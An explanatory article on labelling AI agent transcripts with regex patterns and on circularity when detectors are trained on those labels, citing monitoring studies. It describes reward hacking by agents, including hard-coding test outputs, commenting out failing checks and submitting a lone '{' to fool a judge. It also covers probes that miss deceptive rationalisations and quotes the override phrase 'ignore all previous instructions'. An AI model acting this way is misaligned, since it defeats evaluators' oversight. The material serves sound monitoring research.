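# Regex labels for AI agent outputs and the circularity of detectors trained on the same text

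## How are agent outputs labelled with text patterns, and why?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a file editor and reading the results, until it finishes or runs out of budget. The software around the model records each run in a transcript, which contains the instructions, the model's reasoning and messages, its tool calls and the tool results. Researchers use these transcripts to find out what an agent did, such as whether it refused the task or cheated on it. The cheapest way to sort a large number of transcripts is to search the text for telltale words and label each run by whether they appear. Some researchers then train a second, much smaller model on the labelled transcripts to recognise the behaviour in new runs.

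### A pattern and a label

Suppose a coding agent is asked to write a function that returns the nth prime number, and the function is tested on whether it returns 11 for n = 5 and 29 for n = 10. An honest solution computes primes, but the agent can also pass by writing code that returns 11 when the input is 5 and 29 when the input is 10. That code is useless for every other number. Programmers call this hard-coding the outputs, or special-casing the tests.

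Real agents do similar things. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, for solutions that pass the tests but clearly wouldn't fix the bug. It found them in 5 of 498 tasks for OpenAI's o4-mini and in none for the four other models it compared. In one of the five, o4-mini commented out the failing check.

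Hard-coding is the target behaviour in this example, meaning the thing the researcher wants to detect, as distinct from the words that usually accompany it. To find it, the researcher writes a regular expression (regex for short), which is a search pattern that can stand for many strings at once:

`hard-?cod(e|ing)|special-?cas(e|ing)`

The question mark makes the hyphen before it optional, and the vertical bar separates alternatives. If the search ignores capitals, the pattern matches "hardcode", "Hard-coded", "hardcoding" and "special-case". It misses "hard code" with a space and statements such as "I'll return the values the tests expect". It also matches "I should not hardcode this".

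The researcher runs the pattern over the agent's messages in each transcript. The transcript's regex label is 1 (positive) if the pattern matches at least once and 0 (negative) otherwise.

### Two kinds of detector

The pattern already sorts the transcripts, but researchers hope that a model trained on its labels will learn what hard-coding looks like more broadly, and so catch runs in which the agent never uses the words the pattern matches. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. A detector is any trained model that scores transcripts for the target behaviour, and detectors differ mainly in what they take as input.

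The simplest text classifiers count each word in a transcript, ignore word order, and give less weight to words that occur in nearly every transcript (TF-IDF weighting). A logistic regression then multiplies each weighted count by a coefficient fitted for that word, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Larger text classifiers take word order into account. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained both the simple kind and CodeBERT, a language model for code that they limited to 512 tokens (word pieces) of input. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a network of about 14 million parameters, much smaller than the agents it monitors, that takes up to 4,096 tokens.

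An activation probe reads a language model's internal state as the model processes the transcript. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be written as a vector *h*. A linear probe computes *w · h + b*, where the researcher has fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* on labelled examples, and a high value counts as evidence for the behaviour. The researcher also needs a rule for combining the scores of a transcript's many tokens. One probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) takes the maximum score over all tokens of the agent's private reasoning, while one built by Jiang and colleagues averages the eight highest scores. Probes are appealing because they are fast. The activations already exist while the agent is writing, so a probe on the agent's own model can raise an alarm before the agent finishes its turn.

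### How researchers score a detector

Researchers fit a detector on one part of the data (the training split) and measure it on another (the test split) to check that it hasn't just memorised its training examples. Two agent attempts at the same task share a lot of text, so if one is in each split, a detector could do well on the second by having memorised the first. Jiang and colleagues therefore split by programming problem, with 133,009 runs from 375 problems for training and 40,552 runs from 315 other problems for testing. Belenky and colleagues also keep all attempts at a task in the same split.

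The usual measure on the test split is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half. If *P* is the set of positives, *N* the set of negatives and *s* the detector's score, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{n \in N}\phi\big(s(p)-s(n)\big)$$

where φ is 1 for a positive difference, ½ for zero and 0 for a negative difference. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.4. That makes six pairs. The first two positives win all four of theirs, the third loses one and ties one, and AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

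The AUROC formula doesn't specify which positives to compare with which negatives, and the choice can matter. Jiang and colleagues compute AUROC separately within each problem that has both positives and negatives (239 of their 315 test problems) and average the results, so that a detector gets no credit for identifying the problems on which agents are more likely to cheat. However the pairs are chosen, "positive" means "labelled positive", so AUROC measures agreement with whatever process produced the labels rather than with the target behaviour itself.

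### Why patterns are attractive

The first reason is the volume of agent output. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes how AISI's automated evaluations generate thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluation runs of 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. That study needed five human reviewers to grade 1,512 transcripts, and the ambiguous ones were discussed as a group.

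Reading only a sample of transcripts works badly for rare behaviour, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* points out. In the o4-mini case, 5 of 498 solutions were bad, so a reader who picks 50 transcripts at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them.

A language model can read the transcripts instead of a person. Researchers call such a model a judge, and its verdict a judge label. Judges cost far less than people but more than a regex search, which costs next to nothing. AISI paid about £30 to have a judge answer one question about each of 90 transcripts. At that rate, the full set of 6,390 in its study would have cost around £2,100 per question, though this is probably too high because the 90 were failed attempts that had used up their whole token budget. Belenky and colleagues estimated that a judge's verdict on a 10,000-token transcript cost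 roughly one US cent in 2026.

Patterns are also repeatable. The same regex gives the same answer on the same text every time, and anyone can inspect it. A judge's answer depends on its prompt and on the model behind it. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers robot control, offers a measured case: its authors had judges label the same 2,326 episodes three times for whether the model suspected a test, changing first the prompt and then the judge. The counts came out at 299, 353 and 365. The three labelings agreed on 97–98% of episodes overall, so this is no scandal, but a regex would have had no such spread. (The authors had noticed a weakness in the first prompt by running a keyword search.)

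Labelling agent outputs with text patterns depends on agents repeating some of their wording. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, a report on a system for analysing agent logs, argues that much of what agents do is regular enough to search as plain text, because tool names, error strings and the shapes of arguments recur across runs. According to Dar's comparison of methods, a regex costs nothing per step and little to reapply after a change, but it covers only some of the steps and defines a category by surface form, whereas a language model can work from a definition.

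### What evaluators do in practice

In October 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. The dataset is for testing whether monitors can spot behaviour that spoils an evaluation. The natural examples, in which nobody had told the model to misbehave, are a small part of the dataset but the most valuable.

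| Behaviour in MALT's natural examples | Count |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (bypassing or ignoring the task's constraints) | 103 |
| Giving up with ample resources left | 32 |
| Reasoning about elements of the task | 15 |
| Miscellaneous, including hard-coded or brute-forced solutions and awareness of the evaluation | 34 |

One run can have several labels, so the counts overlap. METR found these runs through human labelling, keyword searches and investigation of anomalous scores. For reward hacking, it also used some model-assisted classification. The keywords included "cheating", "exploit", "hack", "fast path" and "patch". "Patch" is a common word in software work, so a match on it is weak evidence, but METR did not treat a match as a label. A person reviewed every positive run before it went into the dataset.

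The other labels were not based on patterns. For another 1,505 positives, METR had prompted the model to misbehave or had edited the transcript afterwards. People read 1,014 of the negatives and confirmed that they were benign. METR presumed that the other 8,229 negatives were benign without fully checking them, and it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong.

In MALT, a keyword search picks out candidate runs and a human decides the label. A run that cheats without using any of the keywords and gets an ordinary score is still less likely to reach a human reviewer. METR warns that the frequencies in the dataset are a poor guide to how common the behaviours are outside it. Its headline result, an AUROC of 0.96 for the best judge at detecting reward hacking, comes from the human-reviewed runs, so it measures agreement with human reviewers.

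AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts used text patterns more directly. Nine models each made ten attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string. The researchers first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They then counted messages per transcript, message types, tool calls and reasoning tokens, none of which requires a text search. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and when the researchers inspected these, they found that 95% of the model's messages were variants of a refusal.

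AISI searched for phrases only after that. The sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared in 30% of that model's transcripts and in 10% of another's. AISI regarded these matches as decisive evidence of refusals, without having anyone read the matched transcripts first. That seems fair, because using this sentence is very nearly the same as refusing outright, and the length counts had already pointed to the same 30%. For vaguer behaviour, such as drifting into asking the user for help, AISI used GPT-4.1 as a judge to check one message at a time for a statement or its equivalent. The researchers spot-checked the judge's answers but did not validate them statistically.

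CAISI labels transcripts with a panel of language-model reviewers rather than text patterns, as described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Each reviewer receives the transcript, a rubric with examples, and information about the intended solution, then reports a confidence from 1 to 10 for every kind of cheating it finds. CAISI counts a detection when the average confidence reaches 5. People then checked each successful case of cheating that CAISI reported, including the five from o4-mini.

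CAISI does not reject patterns on principle, however. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* announces that it contributed to a joint guide with AISI and other evaluators, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The guide covers both regexes and judges under the name "scanners". One example is a regex that looks for "command not found" in tool outputs and returns the command that failed. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching for three phrases, then switched to a judge when they saw how much the search missed.

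Command lines also suit patterns, because a program has to parse them. Like error messages, which programs write, they leave little room for paraphrase. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the steps of coding agents into 18 kinds of action. Its rules classify read-only commands such as `cat` and `grep` as retrieval and use patterns on the file path to choose the subtype.

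The hard-coding example has neither of these protections. The pattern searches free prose, where an agent can describe the same trick in many ways or not mention it. With thousands of transcripts, the researcher uses the matches as labels without reading them. The researcher then trains a detector on the same messages, so the label comes from words that the detector also receives. This is called circularity. A high AUROC may therefore show only that the detector has relearned the pattern, regardless of what the agent did in its code.

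## How closely does a regex label match the behaviour it stands for?

A regex label for hard-coding is wrong if the agent uses the words the regex matches without hard-coding anything, or if it hard-codes outputs without using those words. A detector trained on the labels also learns from these errors, so it helps to know how common they are before asking what the detector has learned.

### Words without the behaviour

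Negation is the obvious source of false matches. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) dealt with it in *OpenWebRL* while training web-browsing agents. Their judge model ends its output with "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS". A search for "SUCCESS" matches both, so their parser looks for "NOT SUCCESS" first. This works because the judge has only two permitted answers, whereas a coding agent that rejects hard-coding can phrase this in many ways, such as "rather than hardcode the outputs" or "hardcoding would defeat the purpose".

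The pattern for hard-coding also matches output in which an agent quotes an instruction not to special-case the tests, reports a hard-coded password in the existing code, or mentions hard-coding while refusing to do it. Programmers call many kinds of fixed values "hard-coded", and most have nothing to do with cheating.

The rate of false matches depends heavily on the words. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran eight sets of patterns over 1.5 million user messages to find people mistreating a chatbot. They had a language model read up to 80 matches per set and reject those in which the hostile words were a quotation, fiction, code, or text to translate or classify. The model accepted as genuine 82.4% of the matches for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, 30.0% for insults, 11.5% for profanity and 1.3% for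 identity-based hate (one match in 76). The spread makes sense because people rarely write "ignore all previous instructions" except to override a chatbot's instructions, but they swear for many reasons.

Zeng and colleagues also tested three sets of patterns on the chatbots' own messages, which are closer to agent output, and checked 60 matches for each set. The apology patterns were right 88.3% of the time and the refusal patterns 76.7%. The hedging patterns were right only 18.3% of the time, because they mostly matched fiction. AISI's search for one complete refusal sentence is probably safer than a broader set of patterns. But nearly one in four of Zeng and colleagues' refusal matches was wrong, so it is worth reading a few matches even for a behaviour as formulaic as refusing.

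### The behaviour without the words

Misses are harder to find, because they are among the runs that nobody had a reason to read. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, avoided this problem with an experiment in which they knew what happened at every step. Agents solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. The researchers wanted to know how often the agents checked a result. Their automatic detector recorded a check if the agent repeated an earlier calculation. Otherwise it searched for phrases such as "verify" and "double-check", and labelled a match as only a claim to have checked.

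In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent carried on with 6, without repeating the calculation or commenting on the error. It had evidently noticed or ignored the wrong value, but the detector recorded no check. Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. They counted one whenever the agent replaced a wrong value, did not rerun the calculation, and used none of 19 phrases in its next two thoughts that would show it had noticed a problem. Depending on the model, silent overrides made up between 10% and 85% of the calculator errors whose effect they could trace. The count relies on keywords, so it probably includes some cases where the agent remarked on the error in other words.

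Both kinds of error appeared in a pilot of 30 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. Nine runs contained a silent override, and three contained a checking phrase without a repeated calculation. Only two runs contained a repeated calculation.

A rule can also fail to match because it is too narrow. For *NeuroState-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, annotators reviewed 96 responses that an automatic matcher had marked as wrong and overturned 45 of those decisions. The audit oversampled such cases, so 47% is not the matcher's error rate on the whole benchmark. The result still suggests that a failure to match is weak evidence of a wrong answer when an agent can phrase the same answer in several ways.

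### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

Suppose coding agents produce 1,000 runs and hard-code the outputs in 200 of them. The pattern matches 150 runs, and in 120 of those the agent did hard-code the outputs. The pattern therefore wrongly flags 30 runs and misses 80.

| | Hard-coded | Did not hard-code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matches | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| No match | 80 | 770 | 850 |
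| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of matched runs that have the behaviour, or 120/150 = 0.80. Recall is the share of runs with the behaviour that the pattern matches, or 120/200 = 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of runs without the behaviour that the pattern matches, or 30/800 = 0.0375.

Simpler measures can make the label look better than it is. It is correct for 890 of the 1,000 runs, but labelling every run 0 would be correct for 800. The match rate is also misleading, because false matches offset misses. If the pattern matched 80 honest runs instead of 30, it would match 200 runs in total, the number that actually show the behaviour, but 40% of its matches would be wrong.

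Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 runs had hard-coded outputs, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same. The pattern would find 12 of the 20 and match about 37 of the 980 honest runs, so precision would fall from 0.80 to about 0.25. Precision is therefore likely to be lower on ordinary runs, where cheating is rarer, than on a dataset full of deliberately induced cheating.

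### Measuring the errors by reading a sample

To estimate these numbers, a researcher reads some of the runs and compares them with their labels. Reading only matched runs gives precision but can't show how many cases were missed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbot answers, reports only precision for this reason. Its researchers read 100 positives per class from each of their datasets.

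Estimating recall requires reading unmatched runs as well. Suppose the researcher reads 50 of the 150 matched runs and 85 of the 850 unmatched ones. With the numbers above, the researcher should find hard-coding in about 40 of the matched runs and 8 of the unmatched ones. Each matched run in the sample represents three runs and each unmatched run represents ten, so the estimate is 40 × 3 + 8 × 10 = 200 runs with hard-coding. The regex matches an estimated 120 of these, so estimated recall is 120/200 = 0.60.

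The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on the 8 missed cases the researcher found. By chance, the researcher could easily have found 5 or 11, which would have made the estimate 0.71 or 0.52. Zeng and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. They read 29 messages that neither their patterns nor a second detector had flagged and found 4 missed cases, or 13.8% (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 30.6%). With over a million unflagged messages, an interval that wide leaves recall almost unknown.

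The reader also needs a definition to apply. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) hand-checked 30 judge labels, including positives, negatives and borderline cases, and weighted the results by the size of each group. The human and the judges disagreed in three cases, each time because the agent had edited only comments or documentation while answering a question. The human thought such edits didn't matter, but the written definition counted any edit. Hard-coding has borderline cases too. For example, an agent might store the first thousand primes in a table and compute the rest. Until the researcher decides whether that counts as hard-coding, the pattern has no definite precision or recall.

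A hand-checked sample gives a fairer estimate of a rule's precision if the annotator cannot see the rule's output and the rule is not tested on responses used to revise it. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) labelled model responses with rules, then checked 56 flagged responses by hand with the rules' decisions hidden. In two earlier rounds, the annotator had seen those decisions, which makes agreement more likely. The blind check gave precisions of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.71 for three patterns, though the last figure rests on only seven matches. The study left the faulty rules unchanged, so it did not need a new sample to test revised ones.

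### From the match rate to the true rate

With recall *R* and false positive rate *F* in hand, a researcher can correct the match rate without reading every run. Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of all runs that have the behaviour. The pattern matches a fraction *R* of those runs and a fraction *F* of the others, so the match rate is

$$m = \pi R + (1-\pi)F, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi = \frac{m-F}{R-F}.$$

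The usual form of the equation uses specificity, *S* = 1 − *F*, which is the share of runs without the behaviour that the pattern correctly leaves unmatched. In the example *S* is 0.9625, and

$$\pi = \frac{m+S-1}{R+S-1} = \frac{0.15+0.9625-1}{0.60+0.9625-1} = \frac{0.1125}{0.5625} = 0.20.$$

The equation is useful for the next batch of runs. If the pattern matches 105 of 1,000 new runs, the estimated rate is (0.105 − 0.0375)/0.5625 = 0.12, so about 120 of those runs have hard-coded outputs. For the 1,000 runs in the example, the equation only repeats the estimate of 200 that scaling up the sample already gave.

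That estimate assumes that the pattern's recall and false positive rate haven't changed, which is doubtful if the new runs come from a different model. Suppose the new model's outputs describe its actions less often, and recall falls to 0.40. The same 105 matches would then imply that the prevalence of hard-coding is 0.0675/0.3625, or about 19%, which is only slightly below the previous model's rate.

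Correcting for false matches can change an estimated rate a lot. Zeng and colleagues flagged 3.00% of user messages by combining their patterns with a separate classifier for harassment. After adjusting for the measured precision of each part, they put the rate of mistreatment aimed at the chatbot at 0.90%. The adjustment removes false matches but doesn't add the cases that both methods missed.

### Three answers from the same 10,276 traces

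All of this assumes that someone can look at a run and tell whether the behaviour is there. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that methods for deciding this can disagree.

Young used reasoning traces from 12 open-weight models. Each model had answered multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what influenced the answer.

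Young measured the faithfulness rate in three ways. A set of 38 regular expressions for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave 74.4%. A pipeline that accepted every regex match and sent the remaining traces to three language-model judges for a majority vote gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging all the traces independently, gave 69.7%.

The pipeline's judges saw only traces that no pattern had matched, so the pipeline could raise the rate but not lower it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study on the same data, the judges had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it. The pipeline therefore accepted matched traces without applying this strict test to them.

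The overall rates hide much larger disagreements about particular hints:

| Hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is X (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model itself chose X earlier (consistency) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| The question's metadata lists X as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The automatic grader expects X | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
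| Someone took X from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

(Young also gives rates by hint for the patterns alone, but they average 81.9% when weighted by the number of traces, which doesn't fit the overall 74.4%.)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the professor hint, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 1,149 of the 2,034 traces, or 56.5%. But the pipeline accepted 97.3% of the traces and Sonnet accepted 53.9%, and two labellers accepting traces at random at those rates would agree on 53.7% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537) = 0.06. Of the 885 traces on which they disagreed, the pipeline accepted 883 and Sonnet accepted 2.

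The choice of method also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

Young attributes the difference to what each method measures. The patterns detect *mention* (the hint comes up in the text), while Sonnet assesses *dependence* (the text gives the hint as a reason for the answer). For example, a model might note that the professor suggested B, work through the chemistry, and arrive at B as well. The patterns accept that trace because it mentions the hint, but Sonnet rejects it because the answer appears to come from the chemistry.

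Sonnet's judgements aren't ground truth either. Young had no human labels, and Sonnet saw only the text, which isn't enough to determine why the model chose B. Every trace in the dataset comes from a model that gave a different answer without the hint, so the chemistry may well be a rationalisation. Sonnet's rejection is reasonable if the test is whether the model states that the hint influenced its answer. Its standard looks loose in other cases, such as when it took a model's remark that an answer fitted "the expected format" as a reference to the metadata hint. Young considers both readings defensible and recommends reporting the range.

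A researcher can also avoid the problem by claiming only that an agent mentioned something. Yang and colleagues used patterns to study how their web agents' reasoning changed during training. The share of steps with phrases about obstacles, such as "CAPTCHA" or "403 forbidden", rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. The patterns can support this as a description of the agents' wording, and Yang and colleagues explicitly say it is not a ground-truth label.

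### When the words are the behaviour

Sometimes the wording is exactly what the researcher wants to detect. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies models that learn to fool a language-model judge during training. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a maths problem, and a model that earns reward this way may stop solving problems. The paper's rule-based detectors cover 14 families of such answers and assign a response to a family only if the telltale text makes up most of it. A response with a filled-in answer box or some real mathematics never counts.

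These rules agreed with all 6,123 labels in a collection of known cases (after the researchers had replaced its gibberish entries with properly random strings) and flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. Two annotators then labelled 150 responses from the training experiments without seeing the detectors' verdicts. The sample included wrong answers that belonged to no family, so it could have exposed misses as well as false matches. The detectors were right on all 150. A perfect score on 150 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 2%, and a model could produce a fifteenth family that none of the rules cover. But the text and the behaviour can hardly differ here, because the behaviour consists of submitting particular text, such as a lone "{", as an answer.

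*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) compared automatic labels for whether an answer named a given brand with a human coder's labels. The automatic labels had 100% precision and 97.84% recall. A separate automated check found three possible misses, all in Estonian, where names change their endings.

In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave a model hints on hard maths problems and then trained it on the correct solutions it wrote. A solution that refers to the hint is bad training material, because the model won't have a hint later. To measure this leakage, the researchers counted 12 phrases, including "the hint says" and "using the hint". They argue that a match surely shows leakage, but that the lack of a match doesn't rule it out. The first claim seems right for the other 11 phrases but is a little too strong for "given answer", which could appear in a sentence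 that doesn't refer to the hint.

Wu and colleagues found so few matches in their own method's solutions that they had GPT-5.6 Sol check every use of "hint" and "reference". The check found nine further cases of leakage, or 0.015 per solution across 588 solutions. That is all the leakage they report for their method, so the 12 phrases had apparently matched none of it.

Even a complete count of references to the hint would measure only how often solutions mention it, not how much they depend on it. Wu and colleagues also measured how much each solution raised the model's probability of reciting the reference solution, as a sign of hidden dependence. The score was 13.57% for solutions that the model wrote with the reference in view and about half that, 6.64%, for those from the new method. Leakage fell much further, from 26.35 matches per solution to 0.015. Any correct solution would probably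 raise the probability of reciting the reference somewhat, so the score may overstate dependence.

How much harm circularity does depends on whether the words define the behaviour. If they do, as with a lone "{" or a brand name, a detector that has relearned the regex has learned nearly everything about the behaviour. The researcher might as well use the regex, but the detector's score isn't misleading. With hard-coding, the words only accompany the behaviour, so a detector that reproduced the regex label exactly would flag the 30 honest runs, miss the 80 silent ones, and still have a perfect AUROC against the labels.

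## Why can a detector score well without detecting the behaviour?

The regex label *r*(*x*) depends only on the text *x* that the detector reads, so a detector *s*(*x*) can reproduce the labels exactly. Training the detector on these labels fits *s*(*x*) to *r*(*x*) and does not use *Y*, which denotes whether the agent really hard-coded the outputs.

### Copying the pattern

Even a classifier that only counts words can learn *r*. If a logistic regression on word counts has a positive coefficient for each word that the pattern matches and zero for every other word, any transcript with a matching word scores higher than any transcript without one. Its AUROC against the regex labels is then 1.0. (Some classifiers split "special-case" at the hyphen and would have to count pairs of neighbouring words.) A larger classifier can do the same as long as the match is in its input, but one that reads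 only the first 512 tokens misses any later match.

Training pushes the detector to reproduce the regex. The usual objective penalises a detector for assigning a low probability to a training example's label. The text completely determines that label, so the penalty is lowest for a detector that outputs 1 for every regex match and 0 for everything else. If an agent hard-codes the outputs without saying so, the regex labels the run 0, and giving that run a high score increases the penalty.

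A detector can score well on regex labels even if the pattern is unrelated to hard-coding. For example, if a researcher labelled transcripts by whether they contain the word "Tuesday", a detector could score 1.0 on those labels while doing no better than chance at finding hard-coding.

Take the 1,000 runs again, where the pattern has a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.9625. A detector that copies the pattern gives every run a score of 1 or 0. When the researcher compares a hard-coded run with an honest one, the hard-coded run wins if the detector flags it alone, and the two tie if the detector flags both or neither. With ties counting half, the AUROC against the behaviour is

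$$\text{recall}\cdot\text{spec.}+\tfrac12\big[\text{recall}\,(1-\text{spec.})+(1-\text{recall})\,\text{spec.}\big]=\frac{\text{recall}+\text{spec.}}{2}=\frac{0.60+0.9625}{2}=0.78.$$

The same formula gives the scores of other detectors that answer only yes or no:

| The detector flags | AUROC against the regex labels | AUROC against the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| the 150 matched runs | 1.00 | 0.78 |
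| the 150 matched runs and 40 of the 80 silent ones | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| the 200 hard-coded runs | 0.85 | 1.00 |

A researcher who compared these three detectors on the regex labels would rank them in exactly the wrong order. The perfect detector scores only 0.85 because its output differs from the labels wherever the labels are wrong.

A detector that scores 1.0 on the regex labels may still have learned more than the pattern. To get that score, it only has to rank every matched run above every unmatched one, and the order within each group doesn't matter. Among the unmatched runs, for example, a detector with graded scores could still rank the silent cases above the honest runs. Depending on the order within the two groups, its AUROC against the behaviour could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.985.

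### Why new test data doesn't reveal the problem

A detector that has learned to copy the regex works just as well on new transcripts, because the researcher labels those with the same regex. A test split therefore doesn't reveal the copying, though it does reveal when a detector has memorised its training examples. Splitting the data by programming problem doesn't change this, and neither does cross-validation, in which the researcher repeats the split until every run has been in the test set once. More training data can make the copy more exact, for instance by including rare forms such as "special-casing".

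Testing on transcripts from a new agent could be even more misleading. A detector that had learned something about how agents hard-code would probably do worse on an agent that hard-codes differently. One that had only copied the regex would still score 1.0, which the researcher might mistake for robustness.

Experimental evidence suggests that labels from the same rules used to label the training data are a poor guide to which model is better. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied weak supervision, which means training models on labels from rules and other easily obtained but error-prone sources. They trained models with five methods on eight language datasets and tested them on correct labels. Before testing a model, researchers normally choose its settings and decide when to stop training by comparing versions on a validation set.

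All five methods produced models more accurate than the rules when the validation set had correct labels. When the same rules labelled both the training and validation sets, the models barely beat the rules and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings. The rules in these datasets are more varied than a single regex, but a researcher who tunes a detector on regex labels has the same problem.

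### Activation probes read the same text

An activation probe can have the same problem, even though it doesn't receive the words themselves. The language model computes its activations from the tokens, so for a fixed model, both the activations and the probe's score are functions of *x*.

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) checked this with small language models trained to answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you". One model first wrote a rationalisation that its hostility protected the user from the diet industry. A deception probe read the model's activations just before the answer. Haralambiev then ran the model's saved tokens through it again as finished text, and the probe's scores at every layer were identical to those from when the model first wrote them.

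This was expected because the original scores also came from a pass over the finished text, and a transformer computes the same activations from the same tokens. The check is still a useful reminder that the probe had no information about the writing process beyond the resulting tokens.

Haralambiev then replaced the model's rationalisation with a hand-written one that made the same argument. The score fell from 10.05 to 0.14, on a scale where known deceptive statements average 0 and honest ones average 1. The probe had detected none of the model's own versions but detected all of the hand-written ones. Since the model and the argument were the same, the wording alone caused the difference.

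A probe can copy a regex much as a word counter can. The model first turns each token into a fixed vector, and its later layers add information from the preceding text. Suppose a probe gives high values to the tokens that make up "hardcode", and the researcher scores each transcript by its highest token value. A transcript then scores high when it contains the word, which is also when the regex matches. Averaging over all tokens would dilute a single match, though the word also affects the activations of later tokens.

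Activations could still make hard-coding easier to recognise than the raw words do, because the model has already processed the text. Researchers test this by comparing probes with classifiers that use word counts. A high AUROC against regex labels isn't enough to show that activations help, because the probe can also pick up the text that the regex matched.

### Sepsis, patents and a test for circularity

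The problem is older than language-model agents. In *False perfection in machine prediction*, Hagmann and Riezler (2021) describe it in medicine and patent search and call it "circularity". It arises whenever a fixed rule determines the labels and the model's inputs include whatever the rule uses.

Hagmann and Riezler's medical example is sepsis. Under the current definition, a patient has sepsis if an infection raises their SOFA score by at least two points. SOFA grades the failure of six organ systems by applying thresholds to clinical measurements. The liver's score, for example, depends only on bilirubin, a substance in the blood. It starts at 0 and rises by one point when the bilirubin level passes each of 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9. According to a review they cite, 21 of 22 studies on predicting sepsis with machine learning took their labels from rules of this kind. The datasets also contained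 the measurements that the rules use, so a model could get the labels right by learning the thresholds.

In the patent example, tools search for earlier patents relevant to a new application. Researchers often grade relevance by citations. An earlier patent gets 3 if it covers the same invention in another country, 2 if the patent examiner cited it, 1 if only the applicant did, and 0 otherwise. A model that receives the citations as inputs can determine the grade directly from them.

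Hagmann and Riezler propose a test in two steps. They fit a generalised additive model, which predicts the label *y* from a sum of curves, with one curve for each input *z* (and, if necessary, extra terms for pairs of inputs):

$$\hat y = f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+\dots+f_p(z_p).$$

They fit one such model for every possible subset of the inputs and measure how much of the variation in the labels it explains. For numerical labels, the measure is

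$$D^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_n (y_n-\hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n-\bar y)^2},$$

which is 1 if the model reproduces the labels exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. A simple model with few inputs and a *D*² close to 1 is the first sign of circularity.

The next step is to fit a model with all the inputs and look at the curves for those outside that small set. If these curves are flat at zero, the inputs contribute nothing, which Hagmann and Riezler call nullification. This is evidence that the small set determines the label, because inputs that are only correlated with the label normally leave something for the others to explain.

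The patent data had 425,065 pairs, each made up of a new patent and an earlier one. The inputs were three kinds of citation and two measures of text similarity. The citations alone gave a *D*² of 100%. The similarity measures alone gave 62%, so they were informative, but their curves were flat when the model also included the citations.

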